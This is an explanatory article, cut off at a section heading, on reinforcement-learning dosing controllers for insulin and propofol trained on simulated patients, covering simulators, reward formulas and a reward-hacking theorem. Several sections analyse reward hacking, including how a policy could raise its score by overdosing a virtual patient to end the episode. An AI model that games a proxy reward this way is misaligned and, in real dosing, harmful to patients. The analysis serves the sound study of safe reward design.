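# Reinforcement-learning controllers for insulin and anaesthesia trained on simulated patients

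## How dosing policies are trained on virtual patients

A reinforcement-learning controller for a drug is a computer program that learns a dosing rule by trial and error. The program gives a dose, records what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts the rule to raise later scores. The method suits insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes and propofol anaesthesia for surgery unusually well, because in both a sensor repeatedly measures the patient's condition and a motorised pump can change the dose from one minute to the next. Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, identify these as the two most active areas of automatic control in medicine.

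A half-trained program cannot be allowed to experiment on people, because early in training its doses are close to random. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) give this danger as the reason most medical work uses offline reinforcement learning, which trains a program on recorded data without letting it try out doses. In diabetes and anaesthesia, a program can instead practise on simulated patients, because physiologists have written equations for how a body absorbs each drug and responds to it. A computer can run those equations far faster than real time. Each virtual patient is a set of parameter values for the equations, and a program can overdose it any number of times without hurting anyone. Work done in computer simulation rather than in people or animals is called *in silico*. Training produces a policy,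 or controller, which is the learned rule that turns recent readings and doses into the next dose.

### Type 1 diabetes and the slowness of insulin

Two pancreatic hormones, insulin and glucagon, are mainly responsible for keeping blood glucose steady. Insulin lowers it by moving glucose into muscle and fat and into storage in the liver, and glucagon raises it by releasing the liver's stores. In a healthy person, the level mostly stays between 72 and 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to Khodaei and colleagues. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the cells that make insulin, so the person has to take insulin. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, gives an estimate of 9.5 million cases worldwide in 2025.

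Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which causes chronic complications over years. Too much insulin makes glucose low (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death, as Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. This can happen in a single night. Clinicians often summarise control as time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

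Many people with the condition wear a continuous glucose monitor and an insulin pump. The monitor has a small sensor under the skin and reports a value about every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes as a noisy proxy for glucose in the blood. The pump delivers insulin under the skin in two patterns. Basal insulin is a slow trickle that holds glucose steady between meals, and a bolus is a larger dose given at once to cover a meal or correct a high reading. A monitor and pump linked by a control algorithm form an artificial pancreas. Hybrid versions adjust the basal rate automatically but rely on the wearer to announce meals, a requirement Fox and colleagues wanted to remove.

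Insulin dosing is difficult to control because both the insulin's effect and the glucose readings are delayed. A healthy pancreas releases insulin straight into the bloodstream and cuts the supply when glucose falls. A pump delivers it under the skin, so it takes time to reach the blood and more time to act on muscle, fat and liver. The monitor's readings also lag, because glucose takes time to pass from blood into the fluid around the sensor. If glucose is at 220 mg/dL and climbing after lunch, a controller that responds only to the latest reading gives a dose. Five minutes later the reading is higher, so it gives another, then a third and a fourth. By the time the first dose takes effect, the other three are already under the skin and the pump cannot remove them. Many controllers therefore estimate "insulin on board", the amount of recent insulin that has yet to act. *Flexible Blood Glucose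 Control* (2025) uses a simple exponential decay for this estimate, as does Loop, a controller that people with diabetes use in daily life.

### Propofol and the bispectral index

Anaesthetists give propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, into a vein, usually as an initial dose followed by a continuous infusion. Many operating theatres estimate the depth of anaesthesia with the bispectral index (BIS), a score that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. The score runs from 0 (no cerebral activity) to 100 (fully awake). *Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Anesthesia Model Incorporating psi-Caputo Fractional Derivatives* (Zaitri, Zitane and Torres, 2023) gives 40 to 60 as the range that clinical guidelines recommend for surgery.

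Above 60, the patient is at greater risk of being conscious during the operation, and muscle-relaxing drugs can leave them unable to move or speak. Below 40, the patient is in a deeper hypnotic state than most operations need. The excess propofol delays waking, strains the circulation by lowering blood pressure, and suppresses breathing. These changes happen over minutes, whereas insulin takes hours to act. An incision can push the measured value away from its target with little warning, roughly as a meal does for the insulin controller.

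### The simulated diabetic body

Both kinds of simulator consist of compartments. A compartment is an imaginary tank that holds some quantity of a substance, and a differential equation gives the rate at which that quantity changes, which is inflow minus outflow. Compartments need not match organs exactly. For example, "tissue glucose" combines the glucose in muscle, fat and anything else that exchanges glucose slowly with the blood.

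Groups at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova developed the UVA/Padova simulator, the standard model for type 1 diabetes. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes it in full. The simulator represents the body at any instant with 13 numbers, which an appendix to *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) lists with their equations.

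| Part of the model | State variables |
|---|---|
| Stomach and gut (3) | Solid food in the stomach; liquid food in the stomach; food in the gut |
| Glucose (3) | Glucose in plasma; glucose in tissue; glucose under the skin, where the sensor sits |
| Insulin in transit (4) | Two successive stores under the skin; insulin in plasma; insulin in the liver |
| Insulin's effects (3) | Its action on uptake by tissue; two successive delayed signals to the liver |

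The rate of change of plasma glucose, the model's central variable, equals the liver's output plus the glucose arriving from the gut, minus the constant amount used by the brain and red blood cells, the amount the kidneys excrete once glucose passes a threshold, and the net flow into tissue. The liver's output is k₁ − k₂ × (plasma glucose) − k₃ × (delayed insulin signal), so more insulin lowers it after a delay. Uptake by tissue grows with insulin action and levels off as tissue glucose rises. Insulin from the pump affects plasma insulin, the action variable, tissue glucose, plasma glucose and the glucose under the skin, in that order, before the monitor shows a change, and each stage adds a lag. Because of these lags, the equations reproduce the problem of the four lunchtime doses without a separate rule for it.

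A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations. Kovatchev and colleagues count 26 free parameters and consider two kinds of insulin sensitivity the most important: how strongly insulin restrains the liver's output of glucose, and how strongly it promotes glucose uptake elsewhere. The full version has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, whose daily insulin ranges from 17.6 units in one child to 141.5 in one adolescent. When the developers built this population, they had no reliable statistics on how the parameters vary among people with type 1 diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that they took the spread from adults without diabetes, shifted the averages (raising the liver's glucose output, for instance), and drew patients at random from the result. They also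 modelled sensors whose errors imitate those of three commercial monitors, with time lag, calibration bias and random noise, and pumps that deliver insulin in discrete amounts.

Most of the reinforcement-learning work uses a smaller, free copy of the simulator. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, rewrote the 2008 version in Python under the name simglucose, with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. It is popular largely because it is convenient, whereas the proprietary version requires the controller to be a block inside the engineering package Simulink. A 2013 version of the original simulator added glucagon and a better account of low glucose, and a later one added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Other groups have also extended the design. For example, the testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution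 Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 18 state variables, which also cover exercise and the insulin that people with type 2 diabetes still produce.

### What the regulator accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of artificial pancreas control strategies, the stage before a device is tested in humans. Three months later, the FDA for the first time allowed a clinical trial of a closed-loop controller based on simulation alone. Papers on learned insulin controllers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but the FDA accepted it only as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing.

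The developers' later descriptions are somewhat broader. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, refer to "certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms", and *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* also mentions insulin analogues and glucose sensors. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) report in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* that the agency accepted the next version of the simulator in 2013.

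Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them, and write that good performance in silico "does not guarantee in vivo performance". Under the FDA's 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, animal or in silico testing is one item in an application to begin a trial, and feasibility studies and a pivotal study in patients still follow. The decision does not certify a controller just because it scores well on the simulator, and it is not evidence for models of propofol. Xie labels simglucose "for research purpose only".

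The agency accepted the simulator as a test, but a policy learned through reinforcement learning has usually been trained entirely on the same equations. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for such a policy than for an older type of controller designed outside the simulator.

### The simulated anaesthetic patient

The usual propofol simulator is much smaller. It is a PK/PD model, which combines where a drug goes in the body (pharmacokinetics) with what it does there (pharmacodynamics). Zaitri and colleagues describe the classical version before extending it. In the classical version, the pharmacokinetic part has three compartments, which represent blood, muscle and fat. Propofol enters the blood, moves back and forth between blood and muscle and between blood and fat, and leaves the body from the blood. A fourth compartment, the effect site, represents the brain. It is included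 because the concentration that causes unconsciousness lags behind the concentration in the blood.

Schnider and colleagues fitted the transfer rates to measurements, and some of the rates depend on the patient's age, weight, height and sex. The gap between the propofol concentrations in the blood and at the effect site halves in about a minute and a half. Fat loses propofol much more slowly, taking a little over three hours to lose half, so after a long operation the drug keeps draining back into the blood well after the pump has stopped.

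An S-shaped curve then converts the effect-site concentration *c*, in milligrams per litre, into a score:

BIS = 100 × (1 − c³ / (c³ + 3.4³))

The value 3.4 is the concentration at which the score has fallen halfway, and the exponent 3 sets how sharply it falls. Both values are typical, but a virtual patient may have others. At 1 mg/l the score is still 98 and the patient is practically awake. At 2 mg/l it is 83, and at 6 mg/l it is 15. The target band runs from a BIS of 60, at about 3.0 mg/l, to a BIS of 40, at about 3.9 mg/l, so an increase of less than a third takes this patient from the lightest acceptable anaesthesia to the deepest. For the 53-year-old, 77-kilogram man whom Zaitri and colleagues use as their example, the equations imply that a steady infusion of about 6 milligrams a minute holds the score at 50. The pump has to deliver more than that at first, until muscle and fat stop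 taking up the drug.

### One five-minute step

A single dosing decision in Fox and colleagues' set-up is enough to explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Suppose it is 12:00.

The *state* is the patient's full condition at a given moment, which the simulator represents with 13 numbers. The policy receives only an *observation*, made up of the last four hours of monitor readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 48 of each. The policy is a neural network, a large adjustable formula, and it turns those 96 numbers into an *action*, the size of the next bolus. The action can range from zero to a ceiling, which Fox and colleagues set for each patient at roughly a normal mealtime bolus. A single bad action can therefore give a mealtime dose to a patient who is not eating.

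The simulator now adds any food due at 12:00, runs its equations forward by five minutes and produces a new reading. That reading determines the *reward*, the number the policy has to maximise. Fox and colleagues used the negative of the Magni risk, a formula that turns a glucose value into a penalty. The penalty rises faster for low values than for high ones. The cycle repeats at 12:05, and a simulated day contains 288 cycles.

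Training maximises the expected sum of all later rewards, not just the next one, because insulin given at 12:00 has hardly begun to act by 12:05. Each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* once for every step that separates it from the present. Fox and colleagues used 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reading one hour ahead then counts for 89 per cent of an immediate one, a reading four hours ahead for 62 per cent, and a reading a full day ahead for about 6 per cent. With a factor of 0.9, a dangerous low four hours after an overdose would count for less than 1 per cent, so training would barely penalise the policy for causing it.

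The difference between the state and what the policy observes is called *partial observability*. Two virtual patients can have identical readings and doses since eight in the morning even though one of them ate a sandwich two minutes ago. Their stomach variables differ and they need different doses, but the policy receives the same 96 numbers for both, so it must give them the same dose. At best, it can learn that people often eat around noon. Sensor noise hides more of the state. In the anaesthetic case, the hidden state is the propofol in the four compartments, and the observation is the recent BIS and infusion history. The action is an infusion rate, and the reward usually depends on the distance between BIS and its target.

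Learned policies are alternatives to two older methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes the dose from the current distance to the target, the distance accumulated over time and the current rate of change. It is the most common basis of commercial artificial pancreases, but it reacts only after glucose has changed, so it tends to respond late to meals. Model-predictive control uses a model of the patient to forecast the effects of many possible dose sequences, picks the one with the best predicted outcome within fixed limits, gives only its first dose and repeats the calculation. It needs the model for every decision, whereas the policies of Fox and colleagues need one only during training.

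### From health to a formula, and two ways to go wrong

Dosing policies are meant to give patients a long life without diabetic complications or nights of severe hypoglycaemia, or an operation that they neither feel nor suffer from afterwards. No program can maximise these outcomes directly, so training relies on a series of substitutes. The first is a clinical metric, such as time in range or time with BIS between 40 and 60, which doctors can measure and which is related to health but not the same as it. Because training needs a score at every step, a reward formula then replaces the metric. The formula typically uses a sensor reading instead of the actual glucose in the blood or state of the brain, and a simulated body generates that reading. The basic propofol model doesn't simulate brain waves at all, and calculates BIS from the effect-site concentration using the curve above.

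Two separate errors can enter this chain, and the first is a wrong reward. The formula used in training is the *proxy reward*, and the measure of what the designers want is the *true reward*. A reward error exists wherever the two rank outcomes differently. Xie's documentation for simglucose includes a sample formula that gives −2 for any reading below 70 mg/dL, so a reading of 69, which a snack can correct, gets the same penalty as a reading of 30, which is a medical emergency. *Reward hacking* is when a policy raises the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

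The second is a wrong model. Even if the formula is flawless, the simulated body may respond to a dose in a way that real bodies do not, and such a response is called a *simulator artefact*. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the 2008 version, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues at the FDA (2019) distinguish verification, which checks that the programmers solved the equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they chose the correct equations. A coding slip and a mistake about the liver are both model errors, though the slip is far easier to find. Model error is one cause of the *sim-to-patient gap*, the difference between a policy's results on virtual patients and its results in people.

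Harm from a dosing policy is due to a reward error if training would still reward it in a perfect simulator. It is due to a model error, meaning a flaw in the simulator, if the reward is perfect and the harm appears only in real patients. A glucose monitor can contribute to either kind of error. Designers make a reward error if they score the monitor's reading when they care about blood glucose, and a model error if they simulate a monitor that is less noisy than a real one.

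Researchers can find a reward error in simulation by scoring the same simulated patients with a second measure and looking for disagreement. This check can't detect a model error, because the second measure uses data from the same faulty model. Only measurements from real people, or from a simulator with different faults, can reveal a model error.

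## What the reward formulas favour, worked out on paper

A glucose reward is a short formula, so anyone can look for errors in it without a simulator or a training run. They can score two glucose records with the formula and check whether a clinician would also prefer the higher-scoring one. Researchers have not agreed on one reward formula for insulin, and the ones they use can rank the same two records in opposite orders.

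### Five ways to score a reading

The simplest reward is 1 for a reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 for any other. Its average equals the clinical metric, time in range. The reward doesn't depend on how far outside the range a reading lies, so readings of 181 and 400 both earn 0.

Kovatchev's risk index, which dates from 1997, does depend on distance. With *b* for glucose in mg/dL and ln for the natural logarithm, it first rescales the reading:

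f(b) = 1.509 × (ln(b)^1.084 − 5.381)

The risk is then 10 × f(b)². The rescaled value f(b) is zero at about 112 mg/dL, negative below that and positive above. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* gives three indices based on this risk. The low index averages the risk over all readings, counting it as zero wherever f is not negative. The high index does the same for positive values, and the overall index is the sum of the two. The scale is lopsided because, as Patek, Breton and colleagues point out, a drop of 40 mg/dL from 110 brings a significant risk of hypoglycaemia, while a rise of 40 is no great concern.

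Magni risk is a steeper relative of the same formula:

risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

Magni, Raimondo and colleagues introduced this risk function in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (2007) to grade controllers in a simulated trial. They changed Kovatchev's constants "to better suit control performance results", choosing new ones that give a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and equal risks at 50 and 400. The formula above meets both conditions, with a risk of 56.3 at 50 and 400.

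Fox and colleagues printed the risk formula with two errors. The first constant is given as 3.35506, and a misplaced bracket leaves 3.7932 outside the multiplication. As printed, the formula gives a risk of 553 at 70 mg/dL and about 1,090 at 280. The risk keeps falling as glucose falls, reaching zero near 3 mg/dL, so a policy trained on this formula would earn its best scores by killing the patient. Fox and colleagues evidently trained on the correct one. They state that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280, and they report median risks below 10, whereas the misprinted formula gives at least 380 across the monitor's range of 40 to 400. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control* repeats the constant 3.35506. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* has the right constants and bracket but omits the minus sign that turns a risk into a reward, although the rewards it reports are negative.

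Even the correct formula puts the lowest risk at 139 mg/dL, well above the 72 to 108 of a healthy person. A steady 100 mg/dL has the same Magni risk as a steady 194, which is above the target range. When *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* scored a conventional PID controller at several glucose targets, the controller had its best Magni score with the target set at 160, and its total risk was 57 per cent higher with the target at 120. Some margin makes sense for a person on a pump, who is closer to a dangerous low at 100 than a healthy person is, but the reward favours policies that keep the patient's glucose somewhat high.

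None of these formulas contains the dose. Fox and colleagues list this among their limitations, since a policy could use too much insulin without lowering its score. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, designed a "zone reward" that includes a dose penalty to address this. A reading from 100 to 150 scores 10. A reading below 100 that is not rising scores −1, as does a reading above 150 that is rising. Leaving the band from 70 to 200 scores −100 and ends the episode. The formula also subtracts 0.1 × (dose)², where the dose runs from 0 to 5 units.

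The penalty on the square of the insulin dose was meant to limit insulin use, because high doses may build up resistance to it. Squaring the dose penalises the same amount of insulin more heavily when it is given all at once. Giving five units in one step incurs a penalty of 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 if they are spread over five steps. A meal often calls for a large dose at once, so the penalty discourages good treatment then. The termination rule also deducts 100 points for a reading of either 69 or 201, although the two are not equally dangerous.

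Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe a system that once an hour recommends a snack, an insulin dose or nothing to the wearer of an automated pump. The glucose part of its reward peaks at 100 points for a reading of 125 mg/dL and falls in straight lines to zero at 70 and 180. Outside that range it goes negative, by 7 points for every mg/dL below 70 and by 2 points for every mg/dL above 180.

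The table applies all five to a steady reading. The two risk columns are penalties, so lower is better there.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Binary reward | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk | Zone reward, no dose | GUIDE glucose reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 22.5 | 56.3 | −100, episode ends | −140 |
| 70 | 1 | 7.8 | 25.0 | −1 | 0 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 91 |
| 150 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 55 |
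| 200 | 0 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 0 | −40 |
| 300 | 0 | 34.0 | 30.1 | −100, episode ends | −240 |

### One pair of policies, opposite rankings

Suppose policy A keeps a patient's blood glucose at 120 mg/dL for 80 per cent of the time and at 200 for the other 20 per cent. Policy B keeps the same patient's glucose at 120 for 90 per cent of the time and at 50 for the other 10 per cent, or nearly two and a half hours a day.

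Policy A is clearly the better clinical choice. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) lists the consensus targets: more than 70 per cent of time in range, less than 25 per cent above it, less than 4 per cent below it, and less than 1 per cent below 54 mg/dL. Policy A meets all of them. Policy B's time below 54 mg/dL is ten times the limit.

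Yet B spends more time in range, 90 per cent against A's 80. Mean Magni risk favours A, with 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 6.8 = 2.3 against 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 56.3 = 6.6 for B. Kovatchev's index and GUIDE's glucose term both slightly favour B.

| Formula | Policy A | Policy B | Better score | Minutes at 200 that cost as much as one minute at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (time in range) | 80% | 90% | B | 1 |
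| GUIDE glucose reward | 64.7 | 67.8 | B | 1.8 |
| Kovatchev risk (lower is better) | 2.44 | 2.38 | B | 1.95 |
| Magni risk (lower is better) | 2.3 | 6.6 | A | 9.7 |

The other columns follow from the last, which shows how heavily each formula penalises a minute at 50 relative to a minute at 200, both compared with a minute at 120. Policy A spends twice as long out of range as B, so a formula favours A only if this ratio is above 2. The ratio is well above 2 for Magni risk and just below 2 for Kovatchev's index. GUIDE's ratio is only 1.8, despite its slopes of 7 and 2, because any reading out of range also forfeits the 91 points that a reading of 120 would have earned. The zone reward has no finite ratio and favours A, because the first reading of 50 ends the episode.

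A reward error of this kind need not produce a harmful policy. Khamesian and colleagues' trained policies spent less than 1 per cent of simulated time below 70, so they did not exploit the flaw in the glucose term. The relative penalties for highs and lows matter much only when it is easier to trade highs for lows than to avoid both. This is often the case with slow insulin and unannounced meals, because a dose large enough to flatten the peak after lunch can cause a low in the late afternoon. Fox and colleagues tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, and kept Magni risk because it led to less hypoglycaemia.

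### Why ending the episode can pay

Magni risk has a different weakness. The reward is the negative of the risk and is never above zero, so further steps of simulated life can never raise the total. The episode ends when the virtual patient's blood glucose leaves the survivable range, which Fox and colleagues set at 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. Because no penalties are added after that, a policy can reduce its total penalty by killing the patient.

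The size of the incentive depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a constant penalty *c* at every step adds up to c / (1 − 0.99), or 100 times *c*. The Magni risk at 300 mg/dL is 30.1, so staying there for ever gives a total penalty of about 3,000. Suppose instead that the policy gives a massive overdose, and glucose falls in a straight line from 300 to 10 mg/dL over two hours, or 24 steps. The risk is close to zero as glucose passes through the healthy range, then climbs steeply to 189 at the second-last reading and 402 at the last. The discounted total is about 850, more than half of it from those two readings, and no further penalty follows. On this reward, the penalty for the simulated death is less than a third of that for lasting hyperglycaemia, and about the same as for two and three-quarter hours at 300 mg/dL followed by perfect control.

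The penalty in training may have been even lower. Fox and colleagues define the reward on the monitor's reading, which goes no lower than 40 mg/dL, where the risk is 84. If the penalty also stops rising there, the same fall carries a penalty of about 500.

An always-negative reward favours ending the episode early only if the policy would otherwise control glucose poorly. This is narrower than the claim by Fox and colleagues that such a reward is maximised by ending the episode as quickly as possible. For a patient who starts at 120 mg/dL, a two-hour fall to 10 mg/dL incurs a penalty of about 1,500, since more of the descent takes place at dangerous levels. The future penalty is only 112 for a policy that can hold glucose at 120, and about 226 for policy A from the example above, so neither would gain by ending the episode. From 300 mg/dL, ending the episode increases total reward only if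 the policy's future risk would otherwise average more than about 8.5, which corresponds to a steady 209 mg/dL.

Every policy starts out poor, so most of its early episodes go badly. Training compares the overdose with those bad outcomes rather than with the good control the policy might learn later. Once the policy shifts towards overdosing, its episodes become short and provide little experience of keeping the simulated patient alive. The best policy under this reward is still a good one, but training can get stuck before reaching it.

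The remedy was a termination penalty of 100,000, which is more than the total discounted risk any surviving patient could accumulate. The highest risk in the survivable range is 402, at 10 mg/dL, so even a patient who stayed there indefinitely would accumulate only about 40,200. Discounting shrinks the penalty and the accumulated risk at the same rate, so this holds however far off the death is.

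Fox and colleagues tested the penalty by training with and without it on six virtual patients. They counted a ten-day test run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL at any point. The failure rate was 4.2 per cent without the penalty and 0.2 per cent with it. We would expect this drop if the exploit had caused most of the deaths, but the comparison does not establish that it did, because a large penalty for extreme lows would also make a policy more careful if its earlier failures had simply been misjudgements about insulin still under the skin. The exploit as worked out here cannot explain the runs that still failed, since with the penalty a policy no longer gets more reward by letting the patient die. Those failures are more likely to reflect imperfect learning or noisy readings.

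A single penalty of 100,000 among rewards that are mostly in single or double figures also makes training erratic. When Fox and colleagues adapted an already trained policy to a new patient, they removed the penalty and added 100 to every reward. This adds 10,000 to the discounted total of every policy that keeps the patient alive indefinitely, so the ranking of those policies does not change. A policy that ends the episode loses most of that 10,000. Staying at 300 mg/dL forever now earns about 7,000, while the two-hour fall earns about 1,400. The binary reward is also never negative, so under it a policy stuck at 300 mg/dL earns the same total whether or not it causes the patient's death.

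In Basu and colleagues' experiment, missing information caused a policy to overdose and end episodes early, which is easy to mistake for this exploit. The basic policy, trained on the zone reward, received only the current glucose reading, with no record of earlier doses. It tended to overdose to get out of high glucose quickly, and its episodes then ended in hypoglycaemia. When they added an estimate of the insulin still active and kept the reward the same, none of the new policy's ten test episodes ended in hypoglycaemia. Changing the reward formula would not have supplied the missing information. The test used a single virtual patient, no sensor noise and a narrowed survivable range, so it is weak evidence of how the zone reward would perform elsewhere.

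### Comparing rewards with clinical metrics on recorded days

Beolet and colleagues, at the French company Diabeloop, compared reward formulas using records from 100 people who used the company's commercial artificial pancreas. For each patient and day, they added up the reward each formula would have given and measured how closely the totals followed clinical metrics such as time in range and time below range. Magni risk and a triangular reward had the weakest correlations with those two metrics.

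Magni risk penalises lows heavily, yet it correlated only weakly with time below range, probably in part because time below range counts minutes regardless of how low glucose falls. An hour at 60 mg/dL and an hour at 45 add the same amount to time below range, but the Magni risk is 38 at 60 and 69 at 45. The records also contained few lows. These patients spent on average 1.3 per cent of their time below range and 30.3 per cent above it, so differences in how high glucose rose could affect the daily sums far more. The weak correlation may even be a merit, since the formula is meant to register severity.

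A more general limit of this method is that the correlations come from days when an existing controller, designed to be safe, chose the doses. Long spells at 50 mg/dL, as under Policy B, hardly occur in such data. Two formulas can agree closely on all the days that a cautious controller produces, then diverge once a new policy starts to maximise one of them. The check can rule out a reward that is already poor on ordinary days, but it can't show that the others are safe to maximise.

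The binary reward must agree perfectly with time in range, because the two are the same quantity. Even so, Beolet and colleagues found that it was not informative enough at high glucose, and policies trained with it were sometimes unable to bring glucose down after a meal. This is because the reward is zero whether a dose lowers glucose from 350 to 250 mg/dL or lets it rise to 400. The first reward comes only when glucose drops below 180, perhaps hours later, and the learning algorithm then has to identify which of several dozen earlier doses was responsible. Magni risk falls from 43 to 18 as glucose drops from 350 to 250, so a policy trained on it gets useful feedback throughout the descent.

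The policies also did badly on the proxy, so this failure is not reward hacking. But it does mean that designers can't avoid the problem by training on the clinical metric itself. They need a formula with a slope, and any slope sets a rate for trading one outcome against another that the metric did not have.

### Bounded terms and rewards learned from preferences

GUIDE's reward has five parts besides the glucose term, covering meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repetition, because the policy can recommend food as well as insulin. If the reward depended only on glucose, a policy could earn nearly the maximum by alternating snacks and injections all day, a routine no one would want to follow. The extra parts penalise, for example, recommending food too soon after a meal or recommending one action after another.

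A policy could exploit any rule added to the reward, so Khamesian and colleagues put a floor and a ceiling on each rule's contribution "to prevent reward exploitation" and keep the numbers stable. For example, if a rule's value grows with the time since the last injection, the ceiling stops a policy from collecting an ever larger bonus by waiting, but the policy can still collect the maximum every hour. Khamesian and colleagues intend the glucose term to dominate, but whether it does depends on where they set the bounds. The glucose term can reach at most 1,200 points an hour (twelve predicted readings at 100 each), while the coefficients on the insulin rules go up to 2,000 and the one on repetition is 1,000.

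*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* presents PAINT, a method that learns the reward from a patient's ratings instead of using a designer's formula. The patient looks at a past glucose record and draws a line underneath it, from −1 to +1, to mark how close the treatment came to what they wanted. A neural network learns to predict the line and then labels the rest of the record. PAINT then adjusts a policy first trained on Magni risk to raise the predicted score, with a penalty for departing too far from the policy's original doses. The patient can set the strength of the adjustment with a slider.

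So far, both the patients and their preferences have been simulated, with simple functions doing the labelling. The results show the same conflict between formulas as the worked example. Three ways of labelling for a higher time in range raised it by 3.8, 4.0 and 6.4 percentage points, with total Magni risks of about 17,600, 20,400 and 24,200 respectively. The labelling that raised time in range the most therefore also had the highest risk.

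Preferences about doses are riskier than preferences about glucose. One experiment dealt with false lows, the sudden drops in sensor readings that occur when a sleeper lies on the sensor. A controller that acts on the false reading cuts insulin unnecessarily. To discourage this, the simulated patient rewarded larger doses whenever two readings five minutes apart differed by more than 15 mg/dL. A real plunge in glucose also meets that condition, and extra insulin would then be dangerous. On paper, the only safeguard is the restraint on departing from the original policy. That restraint appears to be strong. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the labels to reward the opposite of what the patient wanted, performance fell markedly only once every label was wrong. The restraint makes the system hard to corrupt, but it may also limit the effect of a patient's genuine wishes.

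### When a proxy cannot be hacked

All these formulas can disagree with one another, and a theorem shows why better constants would not fix this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the expected total of one reward and lowers that of the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Time in range and Magni risk are a hackable pair because they rank policies A and B in opposite orders.

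The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an "open set", roughly a policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total. No proxy there can be both simpler than the true reward and safe to maximise without limit.

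The proof relies on a policy's expected total reward being a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action. Each weight is how often the policy reaches that state and takes that action, with later visits discounted. The exchange rates above come from the same sum. If a minute at 50 counts as much as one minute at 200 under one formula and 9.7 minutes under another, the formulas will rank two policies in opposite orders whenever the policies differ by trading each minute at 50 for between 1 and 9.7 minutes at 200. Two formulas can rank every pair of policies the same way only if they share every such rate, and formulas that share every rate are effectively the same.

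Skalse and colleagues illustrate the point with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy, which are related much as a smooth risk is to time in range. In a glucose version, one policy holds a patient at 178 mg/dL all day, which gives 100 per cent time in range and a mean Magni risk of 3.2. Another keeps the patient at 125 for half the day and 182 for the other half. Its mean Magni risk is better, at 2.2, but its time in range is only 50 per cent, which understates how well the patient is treated compared with the first.

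Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for finite lists of policies, or for some infinite sets that contain no open set. For any finite list whose members don't all behave alike, there is a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward and that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. A hospital choosing among four fixed dosing protocols could therefore, in principle, have a safe simplified score. A neural network with adjustable weights is not limited to a short list, because small changes to the weights produce countless slight variations of each policy.

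For insulin, the theorem rules out the reassurance that a formula is close enough to health for a policy to maximise it without supervision. It does not estimate how often hacking will happen or how much harm it would do. If the formula and the patient's health rank two policies in opposite order, the pair counts equally whether the difference is tiny or one of the policies kills. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a policy that would be excellent for the patient but that has a low proxy score and that training never finds. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas simulated glucose varies continuously, but the conflict between exchange rates does not depend on that assumption.

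Beolet and colleagues cap their policy at 10 units of insulin an hour, leave mealtime doses to a standard calculator and stop all insulin when a low is approaching. PAINT keeps its policy near a reference. Both restrictions still allow slight variations of each policy, so the theorem implies that any useful proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward will generally rank some policies in the wrong order. The safety limits exclude the most dangerous doses, which reduces the harm a policy can do by following a wrong ranking.

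## Trials of learned insulin controllers inside the simulator

A flawed reward formula does harm only if training produces policies that it wrongly rewards, and researchers have to train policies to find out whether this happens. The usual reference point is the trial Fox and colleagues published in 2020. Later groups have reimplemented its policy, reused its baselines and copied its scores into their own tables.

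### The 2020 trial

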